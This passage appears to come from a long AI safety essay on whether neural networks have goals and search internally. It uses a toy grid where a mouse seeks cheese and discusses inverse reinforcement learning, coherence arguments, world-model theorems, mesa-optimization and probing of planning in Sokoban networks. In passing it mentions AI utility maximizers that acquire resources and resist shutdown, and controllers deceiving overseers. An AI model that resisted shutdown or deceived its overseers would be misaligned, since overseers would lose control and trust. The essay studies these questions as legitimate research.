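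One remedy they suggest is to reverse the transitions occasionally, so that A usually leads to b. After a reversal, a reward in a no longer means that A is the right choice. A planner that keeps track of where its actions lead can adjust, but a habit needs a more complicated set of responses to do so.

Later researchers have adopted such reversals. *Understanding dual process cognition via the minimum description length principle* (2024) also gives an explicit cue when the transitions reverse. The cue makes the reversal easy to notice, but if it appears often enough in training, a table with eight entries (four for each cue) could handle the reversal. A stronger test uses a change the subject never met in training.

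### The same tests on the grid

For a trained network, the tests can be combined into one procedure:

1. Name the target, and write down what the goal description predicts for each change you plan to make. Do the same for the best rule you can find that mentions no goal.
2. Disturb the system on its way to the target and see whether it still gets there.
3. Make the outcome worthless, or change what the actions do, in some way that training never included. Put the news in the network's input and leave its weights alone.
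4. Look at what the network does before it has experienced any result of the change. This matters for networks with a memory, which may otherwise learn by trial and error during the test, as Gwern's lever-puller does.
5. If its behavior stays the same, check whether it registered the change. One way is to train a probe, a simple model that reads a stated quantity from the network's internal activations.
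6. Retrain it under the new conditions, to see what the network and its training can do together.

On the grid, we can deliver the news by adding a legend to the layout. The legend lists what each of the four commands does and how many points the cheese is worth. Suppose Search uses the legend when it simulates and scores its routes, while Table and Rule ignore it. Table's default move is "up", and the cheese is in the top right corner unless the test moves it. The table below gives the number of starting squares from which the mouse reaches the cheese.

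| Change | Table | Rule | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone moves the mouse along the way | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Cheese in the center | 2 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Wall in the middle of the top row | 21 of 23 | 21 of 23 | 23 of 23 |
| "Left" and "right" commands swapped | 4 of 24 | 4 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Cheese now costs a point | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

Moving the mouse doesn't distinguish the networks, so by Flint's definition all three are part of optimizing systems, even the one that is just a list. The wall distinguishes them only slightly. Rule gets stuck when it starts from two of the squares, and a tester who tried a few other starting squares would conclude that it can get around walls.

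Swapping the commands has a much larger effect. When Rule sends the command "right", the mouse goes left and ends up pushing against the left edge, unless it started directly below the cheese. If we retrained Rule with the commands swapped and it again scored perfectly, the new network would reach the cheese from every square. The network and its training together adapt to the swap, as Kenton and colleagues would expect. In the last test, Table and Rule still go to the cheese, much as a rat with a habit keeps pressing the lever.

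Search does well here only because we assumed that it reads the legend. The legend never changed in training, so reading it would not have improved Search's performance there. A version of Search that ignored the legend would still simulate and compare routes, but it would do as badly as Rule on the last two tests.

A network can also pass without comparing routes. Suppose we add two steps to Rule. It moves away from the cheese if the cheese has a negative value, and before sending any command, it looks up in the legend which one moves the mouse in the desired direction. This version would avoid the cheese when it subtracts a point and would work with all 24 assignments of the four directions to the four commands, but it would still get stuck at the wall.

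## The view that the objective is chosen by the observer

Every test in that procedure depends on the first step, in which someone names a target. A skeptic can object that behavior always fits more than one target, so whoever names one is partly choosing the answer. A goal description would then reflect the person who wrote it as well as the system.

### An objective for any behavior

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior* (2018), the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah gives a recipe for an objective that fits any system. Let h be everything that has happened so far and a the system's next action. The objective is

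U(h, a) = 1 if the system would take action a after h, and 0 otherwise

The system earns a point at every step and any other policy would earn less, so the system maximizes U. The same argument applies to a chess champion and to a robot that only twitches.

We have to know what the system will do before we can write U down, so U fits the system's behavior but can't help us predict it. The same is true of the beliefs and desires in Dennett's lectern example. So "it maximizes some objective" is an empty claim until we limit what the objective can be.

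More sensible objectives can also fit the same moves. If the cheese makes its square smell, the moves that Table, Rule and Search all make in training are the best ones for reaching the cheese, for reaching a corner that smells, and for getting closer to the cheese at every step. We can tell these objectives apart only in new conditions. When the cheese is in the center, no corner smells. When there is a wall in the middle of the top row, a mouse in the top left corner has to move away from the cheese at some point to get around the wall.

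Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a system's behavior and looks for a reward that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). The main difficulty, which they call degeneracy, is that many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. One of these is always the reward that is zero everywhere, because every policy earns the same total under it.

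Ng and Russell suggest picking a reward that separates the observed policy from worse ones as widely as possible. This rules out the zero reward, but it doesn't rule out U if rewards can depend on actions, because every other action would then earn a full point less. Researchers still have to decide which rewards to consider.

### Preferences and mistakes

Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since doubling a reward doesn't change which behavior is best. If a system always acts optimally, we can remove much of the rest by watching it in enough different environments. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the harder case of a system that makes mistakes. They split its policy π into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns the reward into behavior and includes any ignorance, bias or shortsightedness.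 A pair fits the policy if

p(R) = π

Rule's mouse is stuck at the wall in the top row. Perhaps it wants the cheese and plans whole routes, but doesn't know about walls. Perhaps it knows about walls, but wants each move to bring it closer to the cheese and looks only one move ahead. No move from that square brings it closer, so it loses nothing by pushing against the wall. Or perhaps it has no limitations and wants to push against the wall.

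Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always output that policy. So even someone who knew exactly what a system would do in every situation couldn't rule out any reward function without some assumption about the planner.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that the usual remedy, preferring the simplest explanation, surprisingly doesn't help. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program. Running p on R generates the policy for any pair that fits, so no such pair can be much shorter than the policy's own shortest program. But several silly pairs need only a few more lines than that program. One combines the planner that ignores rewards with a reward of zero. Another combines U with a planner that takes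 whichever action gives the most immediate reward.

Reversing the signs also gives a pair of about the same length. Someone who pursues a goal fairly well behaves exactly like someone who wants the opposite and gets nearly everything wrong.

The sensible account of a person is probably longer than the silly ones, because it has to specify their biases in detail. For example, seeing an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of their social security number, changes how much people will pay for goods. A full account would have to include the size of this effect and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This part of the argument is informal, and the whole result assumes a "reasonable" programming language, though nobody has settled which languages are reasonable. In a language designed for the purpose, the correct pair could be the single character "0".

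I think the result is less of a problem for prediction than it seems. All the pairs produce the same policy, so they predict the same moves everywhere. If the shortest program for Search's policy is a search for the cheese, then the pair with zero reward has that search inside its planner, and the description still includes the goal, only in the planner instead of the reward. Reversing both signs is like writing a program that minimizes a loss instead of maximizing a reward.

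The choice of pair matters when someone combines the reward from one pair with a different planner. Armstrong and Mindermann are concerned with AI systems that infer what a person wants and then pursue it. A system that inferred the reversed reward would competently work against the person. The same problem comes up when we use a clumsy network to predict what a more capable successor will do, because we have to decide which of the clumsy network's failures were mistakes that the successor won't make.

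People attribute goals to each other all the time, and they often agree on what those goals are. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that we share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational, and that we can't have learned them from observation alone. It is much less clear that those assumptions suit a neural network.

### Consistent choices without a goal

Another argument that an AI system must have a goal starts from the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause. Suppose a mouse would give up a crumb to swap cheddar for brie, another to swap brie for gouda and another to swap gouda for cheddar. After three trades it has its cheddar back and three fewer crumbs. Proponents of coherence arguments conclude from cases like this that anyone who wants to avoid such losses has to choose as if maximizing expected utility, which is the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their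 probabilities. Under the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, choices between gambles fit this description if they meet a few consistency conditions.

Some people argue that a highly capable AI, having removed any inconsistency we could notice, would look to us like a utility maximizer, and that it would be dangerous because utility maximizers acquire resources and resist shutdown. Shah accepts that it would look like a utility maximizer but not that it would acquire resources or resist shutdown. The twitching robot maximizes the expected value of U and nobody can drain it of crumbs, yet it has no use for resources.

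The theorem doesn't specify what counts as an outcome, so an outcome can be an entire history. A mouse that enjoys trading has then lost nothing it cared about. The three trades would be a pure loss if utility could depend only on the state of the world at one moment, but Shah sees no reason to assume this limit for an AI. He does expect a system that maximizes an explicitly represented utility function to pursue goals most of the time, because such a function would have to be fairly simple. This claim is about the system's mechanism and is close to the definition by Hubinger and colleagues.

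Shah also agrees that nobody would build an intelligent robot that only twitches. But then the reason to expect goals is how people build systems, and the theorem about consistent choice adds little. On the grid, training penalizes every move, so it tends to eliminate networks that send the mouse in circles. Even without the theorem, this is a good reason to expect direct routes in positions like those in training.

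Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replies that Shah's argument is about what is logically possible, when the important question is what is likely. She also argues that a system isn't coherent just because an observer can find a utility function that fits its behavior, since coherence depends on the preferences the system really has. In her example, two couples are sitting in separate parked cars. One couple is happy there, while the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but we expect the second to drive off once the couple agrees.

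Her other example is an assistant that agrees to buy a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a worse membership than it could have had for $5. An observer could say that it likes agreeing to things. If it instead prefers both money and good memberships but weighs them inconsistently, then it or its makers have a reason to change it. Grace expects a system changed in this way to keep roughly the same goals and pursue them less wastefully.

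This is a reasonable prediction about how systems with preferences change, but to apply it to a network we would need to know that the network has something like preferences inside. Grace says that coherence arguments don't obviously apply to a system that only tends to behave in certain ways. She also notes that hundreds of thousands of years of such pressure haven't made humans coherent.

### A mouse with no cheese

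Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the problem goes beyond choosing among known objectives. In one of their examples, the grid contains no cheese. No route is better than any other, so a mouse looking for cheese can't be distinguished from one wandering at random. The measure by MacDermott and colleagues would give every possible behavior in this grid a score of zero, so a zero doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese.

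In another example, a black hole replaces the cheese, and the mouse ends up in the black hole whichever way it goes. Whether we call the mouse a collector of black holes depends on how we set up the model. I don't find either example very worrying, because they show only that some situations contain no evidence about a goal, and the experimenter can put the cheese back and watch what the mouse does.

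The problem of granularity, or how finely to describe the goal, is harder to deal with. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any piece of cheese, or just to stop being hungry. Each condition we add to the description makes it a description of a different goal. We can test any single detail, for example by offering cream cheese, but we could go on adding details forever. In practice, we can stop when the remaining details don't affect the decision we face. Someone protecting a pantry has to know whether the mouse will take any cheese it finds, but not whether it is after the protein. The observer still chooses where to stop, and someone with a different pantry might need a different description.

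Rajcic and Søgaard then add a second mouse. If one mouse sees the other walk away from the cheese, it can't tell whether the other is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. Each mouse's best move depends on how the other reasons, which depends in turn on how the first reasons. Methods for finding the best moves need computation that grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. Measures designed for one agent avoid this by assuming that other agents' decisions don't affect its utility, so their predictions can fail when those decisions do affect it.

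This is an obstacle for a formula that requires a definition of ideal pursuit of a goal. It is less of a problem for goal descriptions in general. They are useful for chess programs, even though the opponent also reasons about the program and nobody can compute perfect chess.

They also doubt that we can settle the matter by looking inside the network. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two classification tasks, and then trained another classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, and they conclude that goals are not directly encoded. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because networks can store the same function in many arrangements of weights. Mini and colleagues looked at a maze network's activations instead, and found some that tracked the cheese and steered the mouse.

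Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that measurements of goal-directedness describe how well a formal model fits a system, not a property that the system has by itself. They would keep the measurements, but they want researchers to state the assumptions behind them and put more effort into simulations that show how behavior develops over time.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, extends the argument from goals to agency. To decide whether a system is an agent, an observer has to choose its boundary, what counts as the system causing its own actions, which goals are meaningful and which changes in behavior count as adapting. If a person is holding a stick, for instance, we can treat the stick as part of the person or part of the surroundings. We can also draw the boundary of a learning system around a whole neural network or only its last few layers, and the best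 policy may differ between the two.

The same choice comes up for the version of Search whose simulated grid has no walls. If we count the simulated grid as part of the agent, the agent has a false belief. If we count only the part that compares routes as the agent, the agent works perfectly and the faulty map is part of its environment. Both descriptions predict that the mouse will get stuck.

The paper gives a philosophical argument without a formal proof, and describes the choice of frame as arbitrary. That seems too strong, because someone making a prediction can have good reason to prefer one frame. A car's speed is relative to a frame of reference, for example, but a pedestrian crossing the road has good reason to measure it relative to the road.

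### How far the choice can be narrowed

One way to limit the observer's freedom is to fix in advance which features of the world an objective can depend on. MacDermott and colleagues rule out the trivial objective by excluding the system's own actions. Suppose a mouse runs clockwise around a block of four squares in the middle of the grid. An objective about actions can fit every move perfectly. An objective that gives a point for each step spent on those squares doesn't favor clockwise over counterclockwise. It narrows four possible moves to two, so it supplies one of the two bits needed to specify each move.

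Someone still has to choose the features. A network that follows instructions might send the mouse to the cheese on some days and to a key on others. MacDermott and colleagues point out that such an agent would look much less goal-directed than it is if the instruction were not among the features.

Another way is to penalize longer objectives. Suppose we have watched the mouse with the cheese in three of the four corners and want to predict its moves for the fourth. A version of U built from the moves we have seen doesn't predict any of the 24 remaining moves, so we need 48 more bits to specify them. With "it wants the cheese", we need only 16 bits, one for each position with two equally good moves. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* similarly proposes, in reply to Shah, that a system counts as goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it works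 by modeling it as a utility maximizer. The twitching robot doesn't qualify, because a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that makes the same prediction by modeling the whole world.

The length depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes it by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be large. The essay also allows a looser version, in which a system seems goal-directed to you if a goal is your best way of predicting it. Shah replies that many of his relatives have no better way to predict their laptops, and asks whether they should worry about their laptops taking over the world. Orseau and colleagues accept this kind of dependence on the observer, asking how much sense it makes "subjectively" to call a system an agent.

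Penalizing length helps with moves we haven't seen, but it can't separate preferences from mistakes in a policy we already know completely. Testing predictions under new conditions sometimes can. The earlier suggestion was that Rule's mouse knows about walls, looks one move ahead and wants each move to bring it closer to the cheese. Suppose the cheese is in the top right corner and the mouse is on the second square of the second row, with a wall immediately to its right. A mouse like that would go up, which brings it closer, and then along the top row to the cheese. Rule instead pushes right against the wall indefinitely, because the horizontal distance is larger than the vertical distance. So the suggestion is wrong, and we could have written down its prediction before running the test.

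We can repair the suggestion by assuming that the mouse doesn't know about walls either. The suggestion then fits Rule in every layout, but so does the rival description of a mouse that wants the cheese, plans whole routes and doesn't know about walls, so no layout can distinguish the two. On a grid that seems to have no walls, the moves that bring the mouse closer to the cheese are exactly the moves that begin a shortest route.

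They differ only in what they predict if someone changes the network. A mouse that plans whole routes would go around the wall in the top row once it knew about walls, while one that looks a single move ahead would stay stuck. If we take the version of Search whose simulated grid has no walls and add them, it finds the six-move detour. If we change Rule so that it ignores blocked moves, it gets past the wall in the second row but not the one in the top row. Both networks made the same moves everywhere before the change, so an observer who saw only their behavior would have had to guess which one would take the detour afterward.

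## Whether goal-seeking behavior implies search inside

Rule and the version of Search without walls show that behavior can't fully determine the algorithm behind it. *Behavior versus structure* gives another example, quicksort and bubblesort, which sort a list into the same order by very different steps. Behavior might still narrow the options. Perhaps a system that reaches its target in a wide enough range of conditions, and isn't absurdly large, has to contain a search. If so, testers could learn something about a network's internals from its scores alone.

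### Where a lookup table comes from

In 2019 the AI researcher Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture. He admitted that neither term had a good definition. One architecture he suggested has a goal and a world model (an internal representation of how the world works), and searches for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal.

A giant lookup table could behave like an agent without having an agent-like architecture. Garrabrant doesn't count this as a direct counterexample to the claim that agent-like behavior implies agent-like architecture, because the only way to produce the right table might be to search for it with an agent-like architecture. A program that prints every possible table doesn't remove the need for search, because someone still has to pick out the right one. His longer version of the claim is that there must be agent-like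 architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to our attention.

The 96-entry Table could be filled in 4⁹⁶ = 2¹⁹² ways. A table scores perfectly if it has the one correct move in 32 of the positions and either of two correct moves in the other 64, so 2⁶⁴ of the possible tables are perfect. Someone filling in the entries at random would get a perfect table about once in 2¹²⁸ tries, or 3.4 × 10³⁸, so we have Table only because a training algorithm searched for it.

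This defense makes the claim much less useful for prediction. Every trained network was produced by an optimizer, so we learn nothing new by inferring one. The search that produced Table also can't help Table when the cheese moves to the center.

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies in a table. Programmers list every possible typed conversation that fits within an hour and in which one party always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. After each later remark, it repeats the process with the conversations that match everything typed so far. The programmers might choose replies that a particular person would give, such as Block's Aunt Bertha.

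Block thinks this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever reply in advance. He compares it to someone who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on what produces it. But he thinks a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would have its own intelligence rather than just echoing its builders, even if those methods were quite unlike ours.

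Block and Garrabrant both trace the table's abilities to whatever produced it, but Block doesn't attribute those abilities to the table itself. Separating the table from its origin in this way is more useful for predicting how a deployed network will handle something new, because the process that produced the network is no longer running.

### Ruling out tables by their size

*Behavior versus structure* comes from Dovetail, a research group that works on Garrabrant's question. Alex Altair led an earlier team that tried to state the question mathematically, in *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* (2024). By agent structure, the team means three parts: a world model that improves as observations come in, a planning module that uses the model to predict the results of candidate actions, and a representation of values that selects among those results. The proposal works like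 this:

1. Take a large class of policies that includes lookup tables, planners and whatever trained networks turn out to be.
2. Run every policy for T steps in each of many environments.
3. Discard any policy whose overall performance falls short of the ideal by more than ε.
4. Discard any policy that takes more than L bits to describe.
5. Work out how little agent structure a remaining policy π can have.

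If S(π) measures agent structure, from 0 for a lookup table to 1 for an ideal agent, the team would like to find a function f such that

S(π) ≥ f(T, ε, L)

for every policy that remains. Ideally, f would approach 1 as the runs get longer and the shortfall shrinks, with L kept small but large enough to allow an ideal agent. Anyone who knew a network's size, how long it ran and how well it did could then calculate the minimum agent structure it must have.

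The length limit is there to remove tables. A table needs an entry for every sequence of observations it might receive. If there are k possible observations at each step, a run of T steps requires

k + k² + … + kᵀ

entries. Suppose the mouse sees only whether each of the four neighboring squares is open, which gives 16 possible observations. The table needs 16 entries for one step, 272 for two and about 1.17 trillion for ten. At two bits per move, that is nearly 300 gigabytes, and each further step makes it about 16 times larger. A planning program can stay the same length however long the run is. Block's machine grows even faster. If the interrogator has only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, thirty turns require about 10⁹⁰ stored replies, while the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms.

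These counts assume that any sequence of observations can occur. If the environments are few or simple, most sequences never occur and a table can leave them out. The length limit therefore rules out tables only when the environments are varied enough.

Some of the policies that remain after removing the tables don't plan. In the team's example, the environments are mazes without loops, and a policy succeeds if it ever reaches the end. The rule "stay against the left wall" solves every such maze. At each square, the mouse turns left if it can, otherwise goes straight, otherwise turns right, and otherwise goes back. After the first move, the square behind the mouse is always open, so the rule has to cover only eight situations and takes 16 bits to write as a table. It works because it takes the mouse along every passage of a loopless maze once in each direction. Such a maze with 100 squares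 has 99 passages, so the mouse reaches the end within 197 moves.

The description "it wants to reach the end" predicts where this mouse will finish in every such maze, although the mouse never plans. The description fails under distribution shift, such as on the open five-by-five grid with the cheese in the center, where a mouse that starts with the wall on its left circles the 16 outer squares forever. A score that rewarded short routes would also show the lack of planning in many mazes without loops. Whether success implies search therefore depends on the environments and on what counts as success.

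Altair's team has not yet defined most of the objects in its formula, so it doesn't call the result a conjecture. The team also thinks a whole family of policies might perform perfectly in the limit with no agent structure. Dovetail's *Agent structure problem* argues that this would be good news, because capable systems could then exist without the structure that makes agents dangerous. That seems too optimistic since, as Demski pointed out, a controller can push hard toward a bad outcome without planning, though it probably wouldn't plan to deceive its overseers.

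### What researchers have proved about world models

The results proved so far concern only one part of agent structure, the world model. The oldest is the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby presented in 1970 as proof that anything that controls a system well has to model it. In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth says their paper's title and summary may be the most misleading he has seen on a math paper. The theorem shows that if a regulator sees the state of a system, makes some outcome as predictable as possible, and has no unnecessary randomness, it always responds to the same state in the same way. It could give the same response to every state, which hardly requires a model.

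Alfred Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) covers a regulator that sees only part of its surroundings, in a world where chance also affects the outcome. The regulator again has to make the outcome as predictable as possible, without unnecessary randomness. Harwood proves that it must then choose a definite action for each observation, and that it can respond differently to two observations x₁ and x₂ only if

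P(S | x₁) ≠ P(S | x₂)

where S is the state of the system. The proof uses the fact that choosing randomly between two actions mixes their outcomes. If the two actions lead to different distributions of outcomes, the mixture is less predictable than the better of the two, so the regulator would do better to choose that action every time.

If a dark sky and a falling barometer make rain equally likely, a good regulator will respond to both in the same way, as if it had calculated the chance of rain. A lookup table with two entries would do the same. Harwood notes that the theorem is about behavior and by itself implies nothing about internal structure. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) also give a weaker reading in *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents*. They point out that artificial life research has produced many systems that perform tasks with apparently no model. In their version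 of the theorem, an observer can interpret a good regulator as having a model, which is close to Dennett's intentional stance.

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) requires much more of the agent. The environment consists of variables that influence one another, each with finitely many values. The agent makes one decision, which affects its score but not the environment, and the best decision depends on the environment. Someone then changes the environment, for example by fixing the value of one variable, and tells the agent what has changed. The agent has to choose well after every such local change and every random mixture of these changes.

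If an agent's choices are always optimal, then in almost all such environments they determine a causal model of everything that influences the score, including which variables affect which others and with what probabilities. If the choices score slightly below the optimum, they determine only an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the lost score.

A mouse choosing between two squares shows how choices can reveal a probability. The cheese is on the left with probability p, which we don't know, and otherwise on the right. We tell the mouse that we will put the cheese on the right with probability q and otherwise leave it where it is. Left remains the better choice as long as

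(1 − q) × p > 1/2

If the mouse switches to the right once q passes 0.375, then p = 0.5/0.625 = 0.8. In their proof, Richens and Everitt similarly look for the mixtures of changes at which the best decision switches.

Walking across a grid falls outside this theorem, because each move changes where the mouse is. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) covers sequences of actions. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, the agent sees the current state, the rules never change and every state is reachable from every other. The agent chooses its actions without randomness and receives a goal as input. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach this square, then that one", or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal of this kind, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

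The agent's policy then determines an estimate P̂ of the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The mouse on the icy floor slips a quarter of the time, so P = 0.75 for a move in the intended direction. If δ is 0.1 and the mouse can handle goals with 101 sub-goals, the error is at most about 0.065. With 1,001 sub-goals, it is at most about 0.02.

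An experimenter can find the estimate by offering the agent a choice between two incompatible goals, such as "Start by going up, then slip at most k times in 100 tries" and "Start by going down, then slip more than k times in 100 tries". The agent's first move shows which goal it chose. An optimal mouse switches from down to up when k reaches 25, which reveals that it slips about a quarter of the time.

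Doing well on every goal is a demanding requirement, but the method can work without it. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, yet the probability estimates were accurate on average and improved as the agents learned to handle longer goals. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent that considers only the immediate results of its actions doesn't need to learn these probabilities.

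*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or sometimes act at random. Agents that sometimes act at random must still encode how the environment works, but the guaranteed estimate is less accurate, and δ must be below one half.

In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that requiring the same level of performance on goals of every length is too strict. They consider agents that act without randomness and use only the current state and the goal. If such an agent is suboptimal, it will fall below any fixed fraction of the best possible success rate on some sufficiently long goal, because small weaknesses compound. For example, an agent that does 99% as well as possible on each of 100 independent sub-goals does only about 37% as well as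 possible on all of them together.

An alternative is to check one transition at a time, using goals whose best possible success rate depends only on that transition. This can show that an agent has accurate information about one part of its environment even if it does badly elsewhere. But the check requires the transition's true probability as an input, so it works only for parts of the environment that the tester already understands.

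### Why a world model is not yet a planner

Suppose a lookup table lists the optimal move for every goal and every history. It satisfies the conditions of the 2025 theorem, so an experimenter could recover the mouse's chance of slipping from it. Yet no entry contains that chance, and looking up a move involves no prediction of what the move will do. The experimenter builds the model from the moves in the table, much as someone could estimate how often it rains from a record of when their neighbors carry umbrellas.

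Richens and colleagues show that the policy encodes a world model, but they are clear that this does not show the agent uses the model to plan.

*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) points out that people use the term "world model" for many kinds of system, and that even a policy can count as implicitly containing a world model.

Whether an agent plans with a model matters when a fact about the world changes. If new walls appear, we can update an agent that searches by correcting its simulated grid. An agent that looks up its moves in a giant table has no such grid, so we would have to rewrite every affected entry.

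The theorem doesn't imply a stored objective either. The agent receives its goal as input, so it may have no goal of its own. Still, an accurate world model is enough to work out good actions for any well-defined goal in the same environment. A system with a usable world model would need only a planner to pursue goals it hasn't been tested on.

### What pushes training toward search

Even if good performance doesn't require search, some kinds of training may favor it. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* (2019), argue that variety does. In their simple model, training has a budget of B bits of optimization to spend, and there are N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. Training can spend the whole budget on heuristics, which gives each situation B/N bits. Or it can spend c bits on finding an algorithm that contributes x bits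 of its own whenever it runs, so that each situation gets

x + (B − c)/N

Suppose B = 1,000, c = 600 and x = 20. With 10 kinds of situation, heuristics provide 100 bits for each kind and search provides 60. With 100 kinds, heuristics provide 10 bits for each and search provides 24. Search provides more than heuristics once there are more than c/x = 30 kinds.

The weak point is the assumption that every situation needs a different policy. Rule, for example, works on an open grid no matter where the cheese is. Variety favors search only when no simple rule covers the new cases, as when we add walls.

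A recent experiment shows how hard it is to tell from test scores whether a network searches internally. *Internalized Experience* (2026) compared models trained on planning problems of depths 2, 4 and 6 with models trained only on depth 6. The mixed training gave higher accuracy in 10 of 13 domains, including 77% against 35% on a block-stacking task. But the test averaged accuracy over the same three depths, and only the mixed models had practiced all of them, so they could have scored higher without searching.

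Limits on size favor the shortest policy that works. That policy may be a planner, because a planner can be shorter than a list of the moves it produces. Listing a route through a maze takes two bits per move, so a 2,000-bit maze solver is shorter than any list of more than 1,000 moves. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that strong pressure toward short descriptions could therefore produce a general solver even if training used only one maze. In mazes without loops, however, the 16-bit wall rule works without search and is shorter still.

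Training must also be able to produce the planner. It changes weights in small steps, and a partial planner may not improve the score. In *The Depth Ceiling* (2026), small networks trained to plan routes through graphs first learned a simple heuristic, naming any neighbor of the starting point. Some then memorized the training graphs, while others jumped abruptly to near-perfect accuracy on new graphs. That accuracy rules out memorization but doesn't show what algorithm these networks learned.

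Limits on computation, however, make search less likely. Hubinger and colleagues expect a penalty on running time to favor heuristics worked out during training, which Millidge calls amortized optimization. A fixed number of layers has a similar effect because it limits how far a network can search. Suppose a network finds routes by marking the squares one move from the cheese, then those two moves away, and so on, using one layer for each step. The six-move detour needs six layers. Winding walls can make the shortest route on a five-by-five grid 16 moves long, which is too long for a network with ten layers.

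A network that can reuse its layers doesn't have this limit. According to *Looped Actor* (2026), Ghugare and colleagues (2026) proved that for some tasks, policies that use more computation succeed and generalize to longer problems where policies that use less computation fail. Memory can also make up for missing layers. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) studied networks that carry information from one move to the next in Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. A four-layer network had more complete plans at first, but a two-layer network caught up over the next few moves.

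## Evidence from game-playing networks

If strong play doesn't prove that a network searches, researchers need evidence from inside the network for each part of the definition of search. They need to read more than one plan out of its internal activations and find something that tracks how good each plan is. They also need to show that altering a plan or its score changes the network's move in the way we would expect if the network were searching.

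Future moves are the easiest part to find, and also the easiest to overrate as evidence of planning. Rule never plans, but on an open grid its two distances determine the mouse's whole route, so a good enough probe trained on those distances could predict every later move. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of networks, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly advise care about what to conclude from finding information in a network.

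Overwriting the position of the cheese redirects both Rule and Search, so this intervention doesn't distinguish them. A better test changes the route scores, which only Search has. Lowering the score of its best route, while leaving its simulated grid alone, should make the mouse take the next-best route.

Games are well suited to studying whether a network acts as an optimizer because the rules are simple and a computer can often check the best move. In the networks described below, internal values also tend to correspond to squares on the board, which makes it easier to guess where in the network a plan might be represented.

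### Plans in a box-pushing puzzle

In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. Researchers therefore often use the game to test planning.

In *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues tested whether a network could learn to plan from rewards alone, without a built-in model of the game or an architecture designed for planning. Their network, the DRC, has memory and runs its layers several times before each move. It rivaled systems with explicit planning, and it solved more levels when given extra computing time before its first move. A follow-up, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), reports that this benefit appears within the first 70 million steps of training, then grows on hard levels and shrinks on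 medium ones.

These results suggested planning, but they were all behavioral. A network that passes information across the grid one square at a time would also do better with extra time, even if it never compares plans.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a DRC stores its plan square by square. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player will next step onto it and the direction in which the player will next push a box off it. "Never" was also a possible answer. Each probe received only the 32 internal values that a layer keeps for one square and had just 160 adjustable parameters, so it had little capacity to compute the answer itself. These probes did far better than probes that received the board instead.

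Bush and colleagues drew the probes' answers on the board as arrows, which usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time. In some examples, the arrows first followed an obvious route that turned out to be impossible, then switched to a longer one. When the player had to stand still for five steps before acting, the arrows predicted its later behavior better. Early in training, the probes' accuracy and the benefit from extra time rose together.

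To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one. They added the internal pattern for "never" to squares on the short path, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The player then solved the level by the long path in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they edited, compared with about 30% when they added random patterns of similar size. They got the player to push a box the long way round less often, in 56% to 81% of attempts, compared with 4% to 32% for random patterns.

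This is strong evidence that the network forms plans and acts on them. The evidence that it evaluates them is weaker, because it consists of examples where the network replaces a bad route with a better one. A simple rule that erased any route that ran into a wall would produce the same result.

### How one network extends and revises its paths

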